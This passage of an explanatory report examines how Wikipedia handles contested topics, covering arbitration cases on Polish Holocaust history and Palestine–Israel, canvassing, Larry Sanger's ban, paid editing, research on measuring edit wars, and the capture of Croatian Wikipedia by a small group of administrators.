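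The block was also easy to get round. One editor who admitted using the Church's computers had already promised to keep editing from a private laptop and public machines. At most, the block made it harder to run a campaign from the office. The Committee lifted it on 7 January 2022, according to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2022).

Wikipedia's sanctions are supposed to prevent damage, but some of those on individuals came too late to prevent much. AGK and Ross quote an editor called Durova, who complained that the Committee had sanctioned people for things they had stopped doing long before the case began, sometimes on old or selective evidence. Some of those people had not worked on Scientology articles since 2007.

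### Jewish history in wartime Poland

In February 2023 the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein published "Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust". They argued that a small group of editors had for years pushed a Polish nationalist version of events that played down some Poles' part in persecuting Jews. Editors they criticised disputed this. The Committee opened a case and acknowledged that it was responding to the article, as Bri (2023) reports in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"*. But it declined to decide what had happened in Poland or whether Grabowski and Klein had their facts right.

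Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee looked at how editors had behaved, and it treated the manipulation of sources as misconduct. Its decision, posted on the Arbitration Committee noticeboard (2023), banned three editors from the topics of the Second World War in Poland and the history of Jews in Poland, with a right to appeal after twelve months. The Committee also barred two of the three from commenting on each other's posts. The final decision did not ban anyone from the whole site, although one arbitrator argued at length for a site ban. During the case, the Committee had also blocked another account as a sockpuppet, an extra account that someone uses deceptively.

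The decision also set a stricter rule for sources. Once somebody removes a source from an article in this area, nobody may restore it until editors agree on the article's talk page or at the Reliable Sources Noticeboard. The rule exempts peer-reviewed articles, academic books from reputable publishers and articles from reputable institutions. In January 2024 the Committee extended it to the same subjects in Lithuania.

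This rule is sensible for a subject that historians have studied for eighty years, but it would be too strict for the copper mine. Anyone could remove the regional newspaper's report on the wells, and it would stay out until a discussion ended. But they couldn't use the rule to keep out the regulator's report, because it comes from a reputable institution.

Klein had a point when she criticised the Committee's policy of not ruling on content. She and Grabowski had complained about what the articles said, but the Committee responded mainly by removing editors, which left others to find and rewrite the bad passages. The Forward's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute* notes that the ruling took no position on Polish complicity.

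Checking citations also misses an editor who quotes accurately from real books but always chooses books that favour one side. Still, a panel with the power to declare what happened in occupied Poland would soon have attracted the nationalists Grabowski and Klein worried about.

The two historians did at least get the Committee to act, which shows that an outsider can correct Wikipedia by publishing criticism that is hard to ignore. The Committee seems to have found this uncomfortable, and it asked the Wikimedia Foundation to produce a paper advising researchers on how to write about Wikipedia's editors and their personal information. The request was reasonable because publicity can put volunteers at risk, but a critic could also take it as a warning.

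### Palestine and Israel

The Committee's fifth case on Palestine and Israel closed on 23 January 2025. *Palestine-Israel articles 5* (Bri, 2024) summarises some of the evidence editors submitted. One analysis covered 12 discussions on the talk page of the article "Zionism" and found months-long debates, the same people returning and major sockpuppet problems. Another examined proposals to rename articles and found that editors divided into factions according to their views on the conflict. Editors of "Genocide of indigenous peoples" had called one formal discussion after another to wear down the opposition. A newcomer with one good source would struggle in such discussions even after making 500 edits.

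The Committee banned eight editors from the topic indefinitely. The Times of Israel counted six from the pro-Palestinian camp and two from the pro-Israel camp. The editors' misconduct included repeated reverts, personal insults and misrepresenting sources. The arbitrators voted 8 to 6 against a site ban for one of the eight and chose a suspended ban instead, which they can activate quickly after a new complaint.

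We can conclude little from the six-to-two split in the bans without knowing how many people on each side were active and how they behaved. Both camps nevertheless read it as a judgment on the conflict. The ADL, which Wikipedia had downgraded as a source the year before, welcomed the bans and said that several of the editors had led the campaign against it. One editor complained to the Jewish Journal, which openly sympathizes with the pro-Israel side, that the Committee had sacrificed the two pro-Israel editors to appease their opponents.

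The ruling did not restore the ADL's rating or change any article. The blogger behind The Wikipedia Flood, which is very hostile to the pro-Palestinian editors, told the Journal that the ADL had misread the decision, because the Committee had punished bad behaviour, not bad information.

Kelly was cautiously optimistic about the bans. Some of the eight banned editors had so much standing among other editors that individual administrators had found it hard to act against them. Kelly hoped that experienced people who had been afraid of the topic would now take their place. Another editor expected the replacements to be just as partisan.

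The Committee also created a "balanced editing restriction", which administrators can impose on an individual. In any 30-day period, that person may make no more than a third of their edits to articles, drafts and their talk pages on pages about the conflict. They may not edit about the conflict in other parts of the site, such as noticeboards. Kelly explained that an administrator only has to find that the restriction would do more good than harm, without examining anyone's motives.

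This idea is useful because it limits how much of a subject one person can dominate, and it does not require proof of bias. It would not help the resident, who has only one subject. Editors could also satisfy it easily by making forty spelling corrections. One arbitrator predicted that within two years the restriction would be either forgotten or "a complete quagmire", but thought it worth trying.

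The arbitrators came closest to ruling on content when they considered the titles of articles about violence in the conflict. One proposal would have barred editors from using words such as "massacre" or "genocide" in these titles without agreement, and let administrators substitute words such as "attack". Bri's summary for The Signpost lists a ban on such words among the adopted measures. This appears to be a mistake, since the Jewish Journal reported that the proposal failed and quoted several editors on its failure, including one who called it the only proposal that would have made a meaningful difference. Kelly thought that dictating exact words had made it unworkable and preferred to limit how often editors could reopen such arguments. For the mine, that would mean choosing "leak" for the title and stopping people from proposing "disaster" again every month.

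### Canvassing

Canvassing means recruiting selected people to a discussion to sway its result. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, but twenty newcomers with the same opinion can still make a minority view look like a consensus. Invitations are acceptable if they are few, open, neutrally worded and sent to people regardless of their opinions. The resident could leave a notice for editors who work on river articles, but she could not email the other people suing the firm and ask them to support her.

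In the Polish case, the Committee told one editor that off-site communication was allowed in most circumstances, but warned him that he had used it disruptively. The Jewish Journal therefore overstates the rule when it writes that Wikipedia prohibits any coordination of editing outside the site.

Supporters of both sides in the Palestine–Israel dispute have broken the canvassing rule. In January 2024 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee announced on its noticeboard that one or more banned editors had been asking people to join discussions and make edits on their behalf to promote a pro-Israel view. The Committee listed 15 discussions they had targeted, including one about whether to delete an article on denial of the Nakba, the displacement of Palestinians in 1948. It banned two editors from the site and a third from the topic.

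On the other side, the Committee banned a pro-Palestinian editor in December 2024 for making edits after off-site requests. In April 2025 it banned two more editors for off-site misconduct in the topic area. According to the Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025), the Committee had reviewed a 244-page dossier about a channel for Wikipedia editing run by the group Tech for Palestine. The Journal, which had published the dossier, has a clear position on the conflict, but the arbitrators still considered the evidence.

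Canvassing is hard to prove because the public record shows only that someone joined a discussion and took a side, whether they found it on their own or followed instructions. In the January 2024 rulings, the Committee relied on technical data and private information and concluded only that the editors had "most likely" acted for a banned user. It could not publish all its evidence, so other editors had to trust its account of much of it.

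### The ban on Larry Sanger

On 22 June 2026 Wikipedia's editors banned the site's co-founder, Larry Sanger. This was a community ban, which editors impose through open discussion without the Arbitration Committee. Sanger had proposed a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity". A WikiProject is a group of volunteers who work together on part of the site, and this one would have aimed mainly to bring in more right-leaning perspectives, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*.

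While editors debated whether to approve the project, Sanger posted a link to the debate for his roughly 90,000 followers on X. He wrote that many people were opposed and many in favour. When a follower asked whether it was still possible to join, Sanger replied that "the playground moms who rule Wikipedia" might block him if he answered either way.

Sanger's first post was public and fairly neutrally worded. But he had spent years telling people that Wikipedia was biased, so his followers did not represent the range of opinion on how to reform it. The administrator Ilyas Lebleu told 404 Media that they had warned Sanger about similar behaviour two months earlier.

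In *An exclusive club*, Bri, Smallbones and colleagues quote the administrator who closed the discussion. He found general agreement that Sanger had canvassed and was not there to build the encyclopedia. Many editors also worried that Sanger was calling for the "outing" of administrators, meaning the exposure of their real identities. In the comments below the report, one editor pointed out that repressive governments had jailed Wikipedia editors after learning who they were. Another had voted for a ban instead of a warning because he saw a credible threat to individual editors.

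Sanger said that a mob had blocked him for trying to bring intellectually diverse people to the site. He called the process a kangaroo court with no formal charges, no designated prosecutor and no separation between prosecution and judge. Lebleu answered that Sanger was trying to turn an open community discussion into a legal proceeding. An editor who defended Sanger in the comments on the Signpost report thought a reprimand and a short ban would have been enough. The editor believed the others had punished Sanger for what they imagined he might do, although the one policy change he had tried to make had failed.

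The finding that Sanger canvassed looks right, but the penalty is harder to justify by canvassing alone. Some editors proposed a topic ban or partial block, which would have addressed the canvassing directly by keeping him out of policy discussions while letting him work on articles. The proposal gained significant support but no consensus, probably because many editors were more worried about outing, which a partial block would not have prevented.

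Sanger's complaint about the procedure also has some merit. A discussion about a ban must stay open for at least 72 hours, but an administrator banned him before then. The ban had to be lifted, and another administrator reimposed it about ten hours later, once the 72 hours had passed. Anyone could also take part in the discussion, including people whom Sanger had publicly attacked. The Arbitration Committee has separate stages for evidence and proposals, and its members can stand aside from a case. Using the committee would have been slower, but the result would have been easier to defend to people who already suspected that Wikipedia's editors silence their critics.

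### Concealed paid editing

All these measures depend on knowing something about who is editing. A firm that would rather not disclose its interest can hire someone to edit under an invented name, and several businesses have sold this service.

Wiki-PR, an American company, wrote and maintained Wikipedia articles for paying clients. In 2013 volunteers linked it to several hundred accounts and banned it. The Wikimedia Foundation also sent it a cease-and-desist letter that year, and added its disclosure rule for paid editors the following year.

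The rule did not end the trade. In 2015 volunteers exposed another network and blocked its 381 accounts. The people behind it looked for businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected and offered to get them published for a fee. Some then demanded further payments to protect the articles from deletion. By rejecting drafts so strictly, Wikipedia had given them a list of potential customers. Many of the businesses were probably too obscure for an article, but any that deserved one had already tried to get it honestly and been rejected.

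Larger clients can work through more intermediaries. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, reported that the public-relations firm Portland Communications had used outside contractors to secretly change Wikipedia articles for its clients. Portland denied the allegations.

These arrangements are hard to prove from Wikipedia's records. If the mining firm pays an agency, and the agency pays a contractor who runs a dozen accounts, the firm and the agency can both truthfully say that they have never edited Wikipedia. Volunteers can compare the accounts' writing habits and technical traces, and then block the accounts. But to find out who paid, they usually need a leaked document or a former employee willing to talk.

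## How do edit wars start, and how do they end?

In an edit war, editors repeatedly undo each other's changes instead of settling the matter by discussion. Suppose the resident adds the well tests to the article on the mine, the press officer removes them, and the resident puts them back. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so researchers can count edit wars across millions of articles and follow a single one from start to finish.

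### Measuring a fight

A count of reverts is a misleading measure of edit warring. *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues, 2011) started with 40 articles, half of them controversial and half peaceful. The peaceful article on Benjamin Franklin had more reverts than the controversial one on the analogy between Israel and apartheid. Vandals often target famous pages, and every repair of vandalism counts as a revert.

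The team therefore devised a better measure, called M, which Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, used to study how conflicts develop. A program first looks for identical versions of an article, which show that someone has restored an old text. It then picks out mutual reverts, in which each of two editors has at some point reverted the other. Each such pair gets a weight, which is the smaller of the two editors' edit counts on that article. The researchers drop the heaviest pair, add up the remaining weights and multiply by E, the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts:

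M = E × (sum of the weights, without the heaviest pair)

Suppose six editors have fought in three pairs.

| Pair | Edits by each editor | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 200 and 150 | 150 (dropped) |
| Second | 90 and 10 | 10 |
| Third | 400 and 3 | 3 |

The remaining weights add up to 13, so M is 13 × 6 = 78. If the researchers kept the heaviest pair, M would be 163 × 6 = 978.

In the third pair, someone with 400 edits is fighting someone with three. The second person may well be a vandal, because administrators usually block vandals before they have made many edits. Using the smaller number, this pair adds only 3 to the sum. With the larger number, it would add 400 and outweigh both of the others. Dropping the heaviest pair is meant to exclude feuds between two people.

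Both choices are reasonable for finding large wars, but they miss some disputes that matter to interested parties. If the press officer and the resident revert each other for a year and nobody else joins in, theirs is the only pair and M is zero. M can be low because everyone agrees, but also because one side has left. If the resident adds the well tests once, sees them removed and gives up, M is zero because she has never reverted anyone.

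To check the measure, Sumi and colleagues read random samples of 30 articles at several values of M. They found that 27 percent of the articles were truly controversial at an M of 50, 60 percent at 1,000, and 97 percent at 5,600. They classed articles as controversial from 1,000 up, so about two in five articles close to that threshold are false positives.

### How common edit wars are, and what starts them

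In January 2010, English Wikipedia had 3.2 million articles. Yasseri and colleagues found that about 12,000 of them, or fewer than 1 in 250, had an M above 1,000. Fewer than 100 had an M above a million.

Most articles are peaceful partly because few people work on them. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, Török and colleagues, 2014) points out that most articles have a single author or a few who hardly interact. An article on a copper mine would probably be one of these, and an error in it could survive for years without a revert.

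An event outside Wikipedia can start an edit war. If a court ruled on the resident's well, people would arrive to rewrite the article. New editors who dislike the settled text can also start one, even when nothing else has happened. An engineer from another mine might read about the arsenic and decide the article is unfair to the industry.

What happens next depends partly on the editors' experience. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024) describes three common patterns of reverts. In a "serial attack", one editor, usually the more experienced, repeatedly reverts another. In "revenge", the second editor reverts the first in return, which is more common when the two have similar experience. In "third-party defence", someone much more experienced than either reverts the attacker. As a newcomer, the resident is therefore more likely to suffer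 a serial attack than to start a war, and her best hope is that a senior editor notices and intervenes.

*Contested Citations* (Yang, Costas and colleagues, 2025) studied fights over scientific sources in about 609,000 English Wikipedia articles created since 2018. It counted a dispute when at least two editors added or removed the same scientific paper three or more times within a week. After merging overlapping cases, it found 2,221 disputes in 1,669 articles. Many were in political science, medicine and history, and very few were in mathematics and engineering. Free papers were more likely to be disputed than paywalled ones, and tended to be disputed sooner after publication. If a hydrologist published a free paper on the wells, editors could check it more easily, and more of them might fight over it.

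In almost every field, the median dispute lasted less than a day, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some unresolved disputes may have moved to the talk page. If a cited paper is removed within a day and stays out, it may have been a bad source, or its supporter may not have come back to defend it.

These disputes also overlapped little with the articles with the highest M, so people can fight over an article for years without fighting much about the research it cites. The article on Jesus, for example, has an M of about 8.4 million but contained only five disputes over scientific papers.

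### Three courses

M is a running total, so it rarely falls. Yasseri and colleagues plotted it against the number of edits to an article, and the line rose steeply during edit wars and was flat during peaceful periods. They sorted the controversial articles into three groups by the shape of this line.

In the first group, which includes the article on the bombing of Dresden, the line rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off because the editors have reached a consensus. In the second, edit wars alternate with periods of temporary consensus, which last until new events or new editors disturb them, as in the article on Japan. Articles in the third group, such as "Anarchism", never settle. Most controversial articles belonged to the first or third group, and only a small fraction went through repeated cycles.

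Every article with an M above a million was in an endless war. The researchers took this as a sign that articles below a million can still settle by themselves. But the pattern arises partly because M accumulates over an article's whole life, so an article whose war never stops will eventually pass any threshold.

They also measured how often edit wars return when no news event sets them off. They chose 44 articles about solid facts and concepts, and found an average of about 1,300 edits between one war and the next. A busy article might get that many in a few months. At five edits a month, the article on the mine would take almost 22 years, so whichever side wins the first fight there may keep its version in place for a very long time.

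### How fights end

A few people do most of the fighting. In many articles, the five most hostile pairs of editors accounted for more than half of M for long periods. The exceptions were mostly endless wars on articles with more than 10,000 edits, where other editors kept replacing those who left. The fighters are not mainly newcomers, either. According to Iñiguez and colleagues, English Wikipedia had banned 17 percent of editors with more than 1,000 edits, compared with 9 percent of all editors with more than one edit, although not all of these bans were for edit warring.

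Editors are supposed to settle disputes on the article's talk page. On English Wikipedia, more controversial articles, as measured by M, tend to have longer talk pages, with a correlation of 0.54. Hungarian editors barely used talk pages and fought in the article itself. Yasseri and colleagues concluded that talk pages may reflect a conflict but do not dampen it. The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because bad disputes would produce long discussions even if the discussions helped. Testing whether they help would require comparing similar disputes with and without discussion.

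The researchers also read some of the discussions. The most active participants argued back and forth and hardly ever changed their minds, while people who joined late had little chance of becoming central to the debate. Arguments were rarely settled on their merits and usually ended because someone from outside intervened, everyone was exhausted, or one group clearly outnumbered the other. These are impressions from reading, since the researchers did not count how often each of these happened.

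Some related evidence comes from Wikidata, a sister project in which volunteers build a database of facts. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) reports that 62 percent of controversial discussions there closed without consensus, although editors were seldom hostile to each other.

If fights do end this way, the result has little to do with where the arsenic came from. The press officer is paid for her time, so she is more likely to outlast the residents, though they may win on numbers if enough of them turn up.

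### A model of editors and their article

Iñiguez and colleagues built a mathematical model to study why some articles settle while others never do. Each editor in the model has an opinion between 0 and 1, and the article has a position on the same scale. For the wells, 0 could mean that all the arsenic came from the local rock and 1 that it all came from the leak.

When two editors talk, both move towards the middle if their opinions differ by less than a certain tolerance. Otherwise they ignore each other. If editors can only talk and their tolerance is low, they divide into camps that never reunite.

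Editors also interact with the article. An editor who finds it too far from her own opinion changes it to bring it closer. If it is close enough, she leaves it alone and her opinion moves towards the article's.

Suppose the article stands at 0.4, editors accept a version within 0.2 of their own opinion, and every change covers half the distance between the two. The resident, at 0.9, finds the article unacceptable and moves it to 0.65. The press officer, at 0.1, then moves it back to 0.375. A third editor, at 0.5, finds this version close enough, so she leaves it alone and shifts her own opinion to about 0.44. The resident and the press officer are in an edit war, and reading the article has changed the opinion of an editor who took no part in it.

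If nobody joins or leaves, such a group always agrees in the end. Eventually, by chance, a dissatisfied editor makes several changes in a row that bring the article within her tolerance. From then on, the article moves her opinion towards the majority's. Editors who would no longer listen to each other can therefore still influence each other through the article. But agreement can take an astronomically long time, and under some settings it lies near one of the extremes, even though the largest group began in the middle.

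Because editors come and go on the real Wikipedia, the researchers occasionally replaced a simulated editor with a newcomer whose opinion was random. If editors were tolerant enough, the article still settled permanently. At lower tolerances, the result depended on whether the group could finish one dispute before newcomers started another. A few newcomers at one extreme caused little trouble because a small change to the article satisfied them, but newcomers at both extremes caused long wars because every change that pleased one side annoyed the other. In one set of simulations, tripling the replacement rate turned a mostly peaceful article into one that was almost always at war.

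With suitable settings, the model reproduced all three courses of conflict, and its periods of peace had about the same distribution of lengths as those in selected Wikipedia articles. This shows that a flow of new editors could produce endless wars, but it is weaker evidence that this happens on Wikipedia, because the researchers tuned the settings to fit and could not observe real editors' opinions. They also gave all editors the same tolerance and represented every dispute as a single scale between two extremes.

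Under the model, restricting new accounts might calm an article by slowing the arrival of newcomers. Protecting a page from editing has this effect, and Yasseri recommends it for highly contested articles. More surprisingly, he reports that banning editors with extreme opinions delayed consensus in later simulations, because their edits had helped break deadlocks. This is a weak argument for tolerating real extremists, who may also insult people or invent sources, which the simulated editors could not do.

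More importantly, the model leaves out evidence. Its editors have no laboratory reports to read, and it includes no fact about where the arsenic really came from, so they would agree on a falsehood as readily as on the truth. Yasseri himself warns that the consensus may not reflect the editors' range of opinions, "let alone the objective truth".

### Do opponents write better articles?

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) found in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* that disagreement can also be useful. They compared the political make-up of each article's editors with the article's quality, using edits up to December 2016 to about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science.

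The researchers could not ask millions of editors how they voted, so they inferred each editor's politics from the articles that person edited. They counted editors as conservative if they wrote mostly in articles about American conservatism, and as liberal if they wrote mostly in articles about American liberalism. Scores ran from −1 to +1, and people who edited only occasionally scored close to zero. The researchers measured a team's polarisation by the variance of its members' scores, which is low when members are politically alike and high when they come from both ends of the scale. A program then graded each article on Wikipedia's six-step quality scale, from "stub" to "featured article".

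More polarised teams had better articles on politics, social issues and science, even after the researchers allowed for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. One extra unit of polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 in politics and about 2 in each of the other two fields.

The effect is modest but still worth having. The figure of 19 is for a one-unit difference in variance, which is the full distance from a team whose members all have the same score to one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A difference of that size between two teams would raise the odds by about 12 percent in politics and less than 3 percent in science.

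The talk pages offer a possible explanation. Polarised teams argued more but less abusively, and they focused on fewer subjects. They also cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those on neutrality and original research. Editors have good reason to find a proper source when an opponent will challenge every weak sentence. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) similarly describes political division among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength.

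This does not contradict the more pessimistic findings about talk pages, because Yasseri's team looked at whether talk stopped people from reverting each other, while Shi's team looked at the quality of the articles. An article can improve during a long quarrel. One editor surveyed by Shi's team recalled an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality, but admitted that the article was better for it.

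These findings have several limitations. Nobody assigned editors to articles at random, so good articles may attract a wider range of people, or those willing to work with opponents may be better editors anyway. The measure of politics is also rough, since someone who writes at length about conservatism may be one of its critics. When the researchers checked their scores against a survey, only 28 responses were usable for the comparison, and the correlation was 0.35. The program that graded quality chose the right grade 63 percent of the time, although it was rarely wrong by more than one step. It was trained on editors' grades and could not check whether an article was true.

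The study also concerns disputes between balanced sides. Some survey respondents described trying to correct an article that a like-minded group was guarding. These conflicts were more bitter and often ended in a ban. A resident facing three of the mine's employees would be in this position, and her disagreement would probably do little to improve the article. Even a politically mixed team might not help her, since a Democrat and a Republican could both work for the mine.

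### Twenty years of blocks

When editors cannot end a fight themselves, an administrator may end it by blocking someone. In *What 20 million bans reveal about the strain on Wikipedia's volunteers*, McGrady (2026) describes his study, published in December 2025, of every block on English Wikipedia from 2004 to 2024. The number of blocks has risen sharply, mainly because automated programs now block open proxies before anyone misuses them. These preemptive blocks account for most blocking activity, according to the study's abstract, quoted by Bayer and Bri. McGrady set them aside to study the blocks of actual people.

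In the early years, most of those blocks were for vandalism. Today only about a quarter are, while blocks for promotional editing and sockpuppetry have increased. The increase could mean that more people now try to influence Wikipedia for their own purposes, or that administrators have become better at spotting them.

Blocks have become longer on average, and administrators more often give a general reason such as "disruption". McGrady connects both changes with administrators' workload. English Wikipedia has slightly more than 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011, although it passed seven million articles in May 2025. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026) found that administrator numbers had been falling in about two-thirds of the most active language editions, though they were stable or growing in over half of all editions.

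A long block with a vague reason may stop a fight efficiently, but it is hard on someone who broke the rules while being right about the facts. If an administrator blocks the resident for "disruption", she may not realise that she broke the revert limit and could easily conclude that Wikipedia objects to the well tests. McGrady notes that people who find a sanction vague or unfair are more likely to leave or persist than to change their behaviour.

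The log records the account, the length of the block and a short reason, but not whether the disputed sentence was accurate or what happened to it afterwards.

### Agreement and truth

Suppose nobody has reverted anyone on the article about the mine for three years. Perhaps someone produced the regulator's report and everybody accepted it. Perhaps the resident gave up, or an administrator blocked her. Perhaps the article says that 900,000 litres escaped, and no reader has ever checked. A graph of M would look the same in each case.

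A fierce edit war is an equally poor guide to the evidence. "Global warming" was among the ten most controversial articles on English Wikipedia by this measure, although scientists overwhelmingly agree on the main cause. Wikipedia's edit histories can show which claims people contest, how many people contest them and how long a version lasts. But even a single removal can be misread, because an editor who deletes a controversy from an article may be moving it to its own page or waiting for better sources, as Johnson and colleagues point out.

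To learn whether edit wars lead to the truth, researchers would need a standard outside Wikipedia. They could collect old disputes over facts that somebody has since established, such as a volume of water or the date of a death, and check how often the winning version was right. They could also compare disputes that ended in agreement with those that ended in a block or silence. Neither the measure of conflict nor the study of mixed teams does this. A developer could still use M to find subjects on which a chatbot's answers need extra care, but someone would have to read the regulator's report to find out how much water escaped.

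## Can Wikipedia's own safeguards be captured, or lock in a bias?

Each language edition of Wikipedia writes its own policies, chooses its own administrators and settles its own disputes. A group that controls the administrator posts can use blocks, bans and sourcing rules against its critics, as one group did on Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade. English Wikipedia would be much harder to take over, but its critics think it has an entrenched slant even when editors follow the rules.

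### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

Croatian Wikipedia opened in February 2003. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill use interviews with editors to reconstruct what followed. One interviewee said the new leader wanted to "rule Wikipedia". For a while this person was practically the only active bureaucrat (an editor who can appoint administrators), so anyone who wanted a post needed the leader's favour.

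A second administrator gathered a personal following and moved decisions to private channels on services such as Discord and Telegram. A steward, one of the elected volunteers with powers across all Wikipedia editions, told the researchers that this administrator "installed a bunch of friendly admins" and two checkusers. Checkusers can see the network addresses behind accounts, which helps them detect sockpuppets. According to the steward, one of these checkusers later fabricated such data to try to clear the administrator during an investigation.

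The group also rigged elections with sockpuppets (false accounts). An administrator called Kubura ran about eighty of these accounts. In 2014 fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month on the whole edition, so a few dozen false accounts could easily decide a vote.

Once it held these posts, the group distorted Croatian Wikipedia's coverage of the country's history. The Ustaše, a fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945, murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article on the regime's camp at Jasenovac called it a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave the much lower death tolls claimed by known deniers the same weight as historians' figures.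 The group also played down the convictions of Croatians for war crimes in the 1990s. One member edited a far-right web portal and passed off his own articles there as reliable sources.

Editors who objected had to deal with the same administrators. One administrator cited a policy against hate speech to block someone who had pointed out the edition's far-right bias. Others watched recent changes and repeatedly deleted additions about gay rights and similar subjects, citing faults in language or style. The edition had no written policy on blocking, and its page about administrators did not explain how to remove one, so a blocked editor had no rule to appeal to. Many people stopped editing, so the group made up a larger share of the editors who remained.

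Complaints went back to about 2007. In September 2013 a newspaper put the story on its front page, and Croatia's education minister told pupils to use the English edition instead. Volunteers also opened a public discussion on the site where editors from all Wikimedia projects coordinate. None of this removed the group. According to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), a later discussion finally led to Kubura's ban from every project in November 2020, and others in the group lost their administrator rights by March 2021. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* credits the ban to the Wikimedia Foundation, but volunteers had done most of the work.

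In June 2021, the Foundation published an assessment by an anonymous outside expert who speaks the language. It concluded that the group had held undue control from at least 2011 to 2020 and had deliberately distorted articles to match the views of the Croatian radical right. The expert thought the members were probably real-life friends, sympathisers and political allies. Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* quotes further findings that the group had distorted hundreds of articles and believed that an encyclopedia for Croatia "should therefore reflect conservative, patriotic points of view".

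The assessment advised Croatian editors to keep rebuilding their local rules with outside help, to choose administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions, and to consider merging with them. It also warned that the banned administrators could return under new names. The expert considered it a significant weakness in how Wikimedia governs itself that public discussions had not solved the problem sooner. A Foundation official, Jan Eissfeldt, conceded to Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

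The report deserves some caution because the Foundation commissioned it on a failure that was partly its own, and nobody can put questions to the author. But anyone who reads Croatian can check the article histories, and journalists had described the same distortions earlier. Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, also linked them to a historical revisionism that had by then entered mainstream Croatian politics.

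### Why the neighbouring editions fared differently

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian understand one another, but each language has its own Wikipedia, alongside an older Serbo-Croatian one. The assessment partly blamed this split for the capture of the Croatian edition, because it let editors sort themselves by nationality and politics, away from opponents who would have challenged them. But the Serbian and Bosnian editions had split off too, and they apparently had not been captured.

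Kharazian, Starbird and Hill tried to explain the difference. They interviewed 15 people in 2022: five Croatian editors, four Serbian editors, five people who worked across editions and one from English Wikipedia. They coded the transcripts line by line, grouped the codes into themes, and compared the editions' policy pages. They also collected figures on the editions' size, with monthly averages from 2016 onwards.

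| Edition | Articles | Active editors a month | Readers' devices a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

The researchers think that nationalists had little reason to take over the two smallest communities, though these should have been the easiest to overwhelm, because the Bosnian edition had few readers and the Serbo-Croatian one had no nation behind it. One interviewee called the Serbo-Croatian edition a place for "outcasts". The other two editions, Croatian and Serbian, were about equally attractive targets.

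The Serbian edition had given out administrative roles much more freely. One of its founders gave administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat rights after two. This produced a mixed leadership that no faction controlled. One editor put the balance between liberals and right-wingers at "really like 50-50".

It also had more written rules. Its policies limited what administrators could block people for and explained how to remove an administrator. Voters in elections needed an account at least three months old and a minimum number of recent edits, which makes it harder to vote with sockpuppets. Supporters had also set up a charity, Wikimedia Serbia. Such groups rarely get involved in what articles say, but their public work makes outsiders more likely to notice a takeover.

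The researchers conclude that an attractive target is most at risk of capture when a closed group runs the edition through personal relationships, and least at risk when administrative posts are open and rules are formal. The risk is moderate when an edition has only open posts or only formal rules. An edition with open posts but no formal rules can't easily remove a bad administrator, and one with formal rules but closed posts relies on insiders to enforce them.

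The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single capture. The interviewees already knew the outcome, and one of those explaining Serbian Wikipedia's success was one of its founders. Serbian also has more native speakers than Croatian, about 7.3 million against 4.9 million, which may account for some of the difference. Bri and Bayer (2024), in *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, add that none of the three researchers spoke the languages fluently. They also regret that the researchers, who mention Chinese Wikipedia as a case of government pressure, did not ask whether its design could have protected the Croatian edition. Chinese Wikipedia kept mainland, Hong Kong, Taiwanese and Singaporean editors together by converting automatically between scripts and adopting a policy against regional bias.

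A shared edition does not guarantee protection from capture, though. In 2021 the Foundation banned seven mainland Chinese users of the Chinese-language edition, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* reports that editors have also complained of administrators abusing their powers on the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions. The complaints about the Azerbaijani edition described sockpuppets, private chat groups and revisionist articles about the Armenian genocide.

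Serbian Wikipedia now looks less like a success. On 30 March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of the site's administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia projects, without giving public reasons. Two Serbian magazines had earlier reported nationalist bias in the site's articles on the Yugoslav wars and pro-government wording in those on anti-corruption protests. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) cites an experienced Serbian editor who said that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government and did not seem to act as a group.

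These bans suggest that giving out administrator posts freely in the early 2000s may not protect the edition from capture twenty years later, though they do not prove that anyone captured it. The edition has 704,000 articles and only ten active administrators, and three more administrators asked to give up their rights after the bans.

### How slanted is English Wikipedia?

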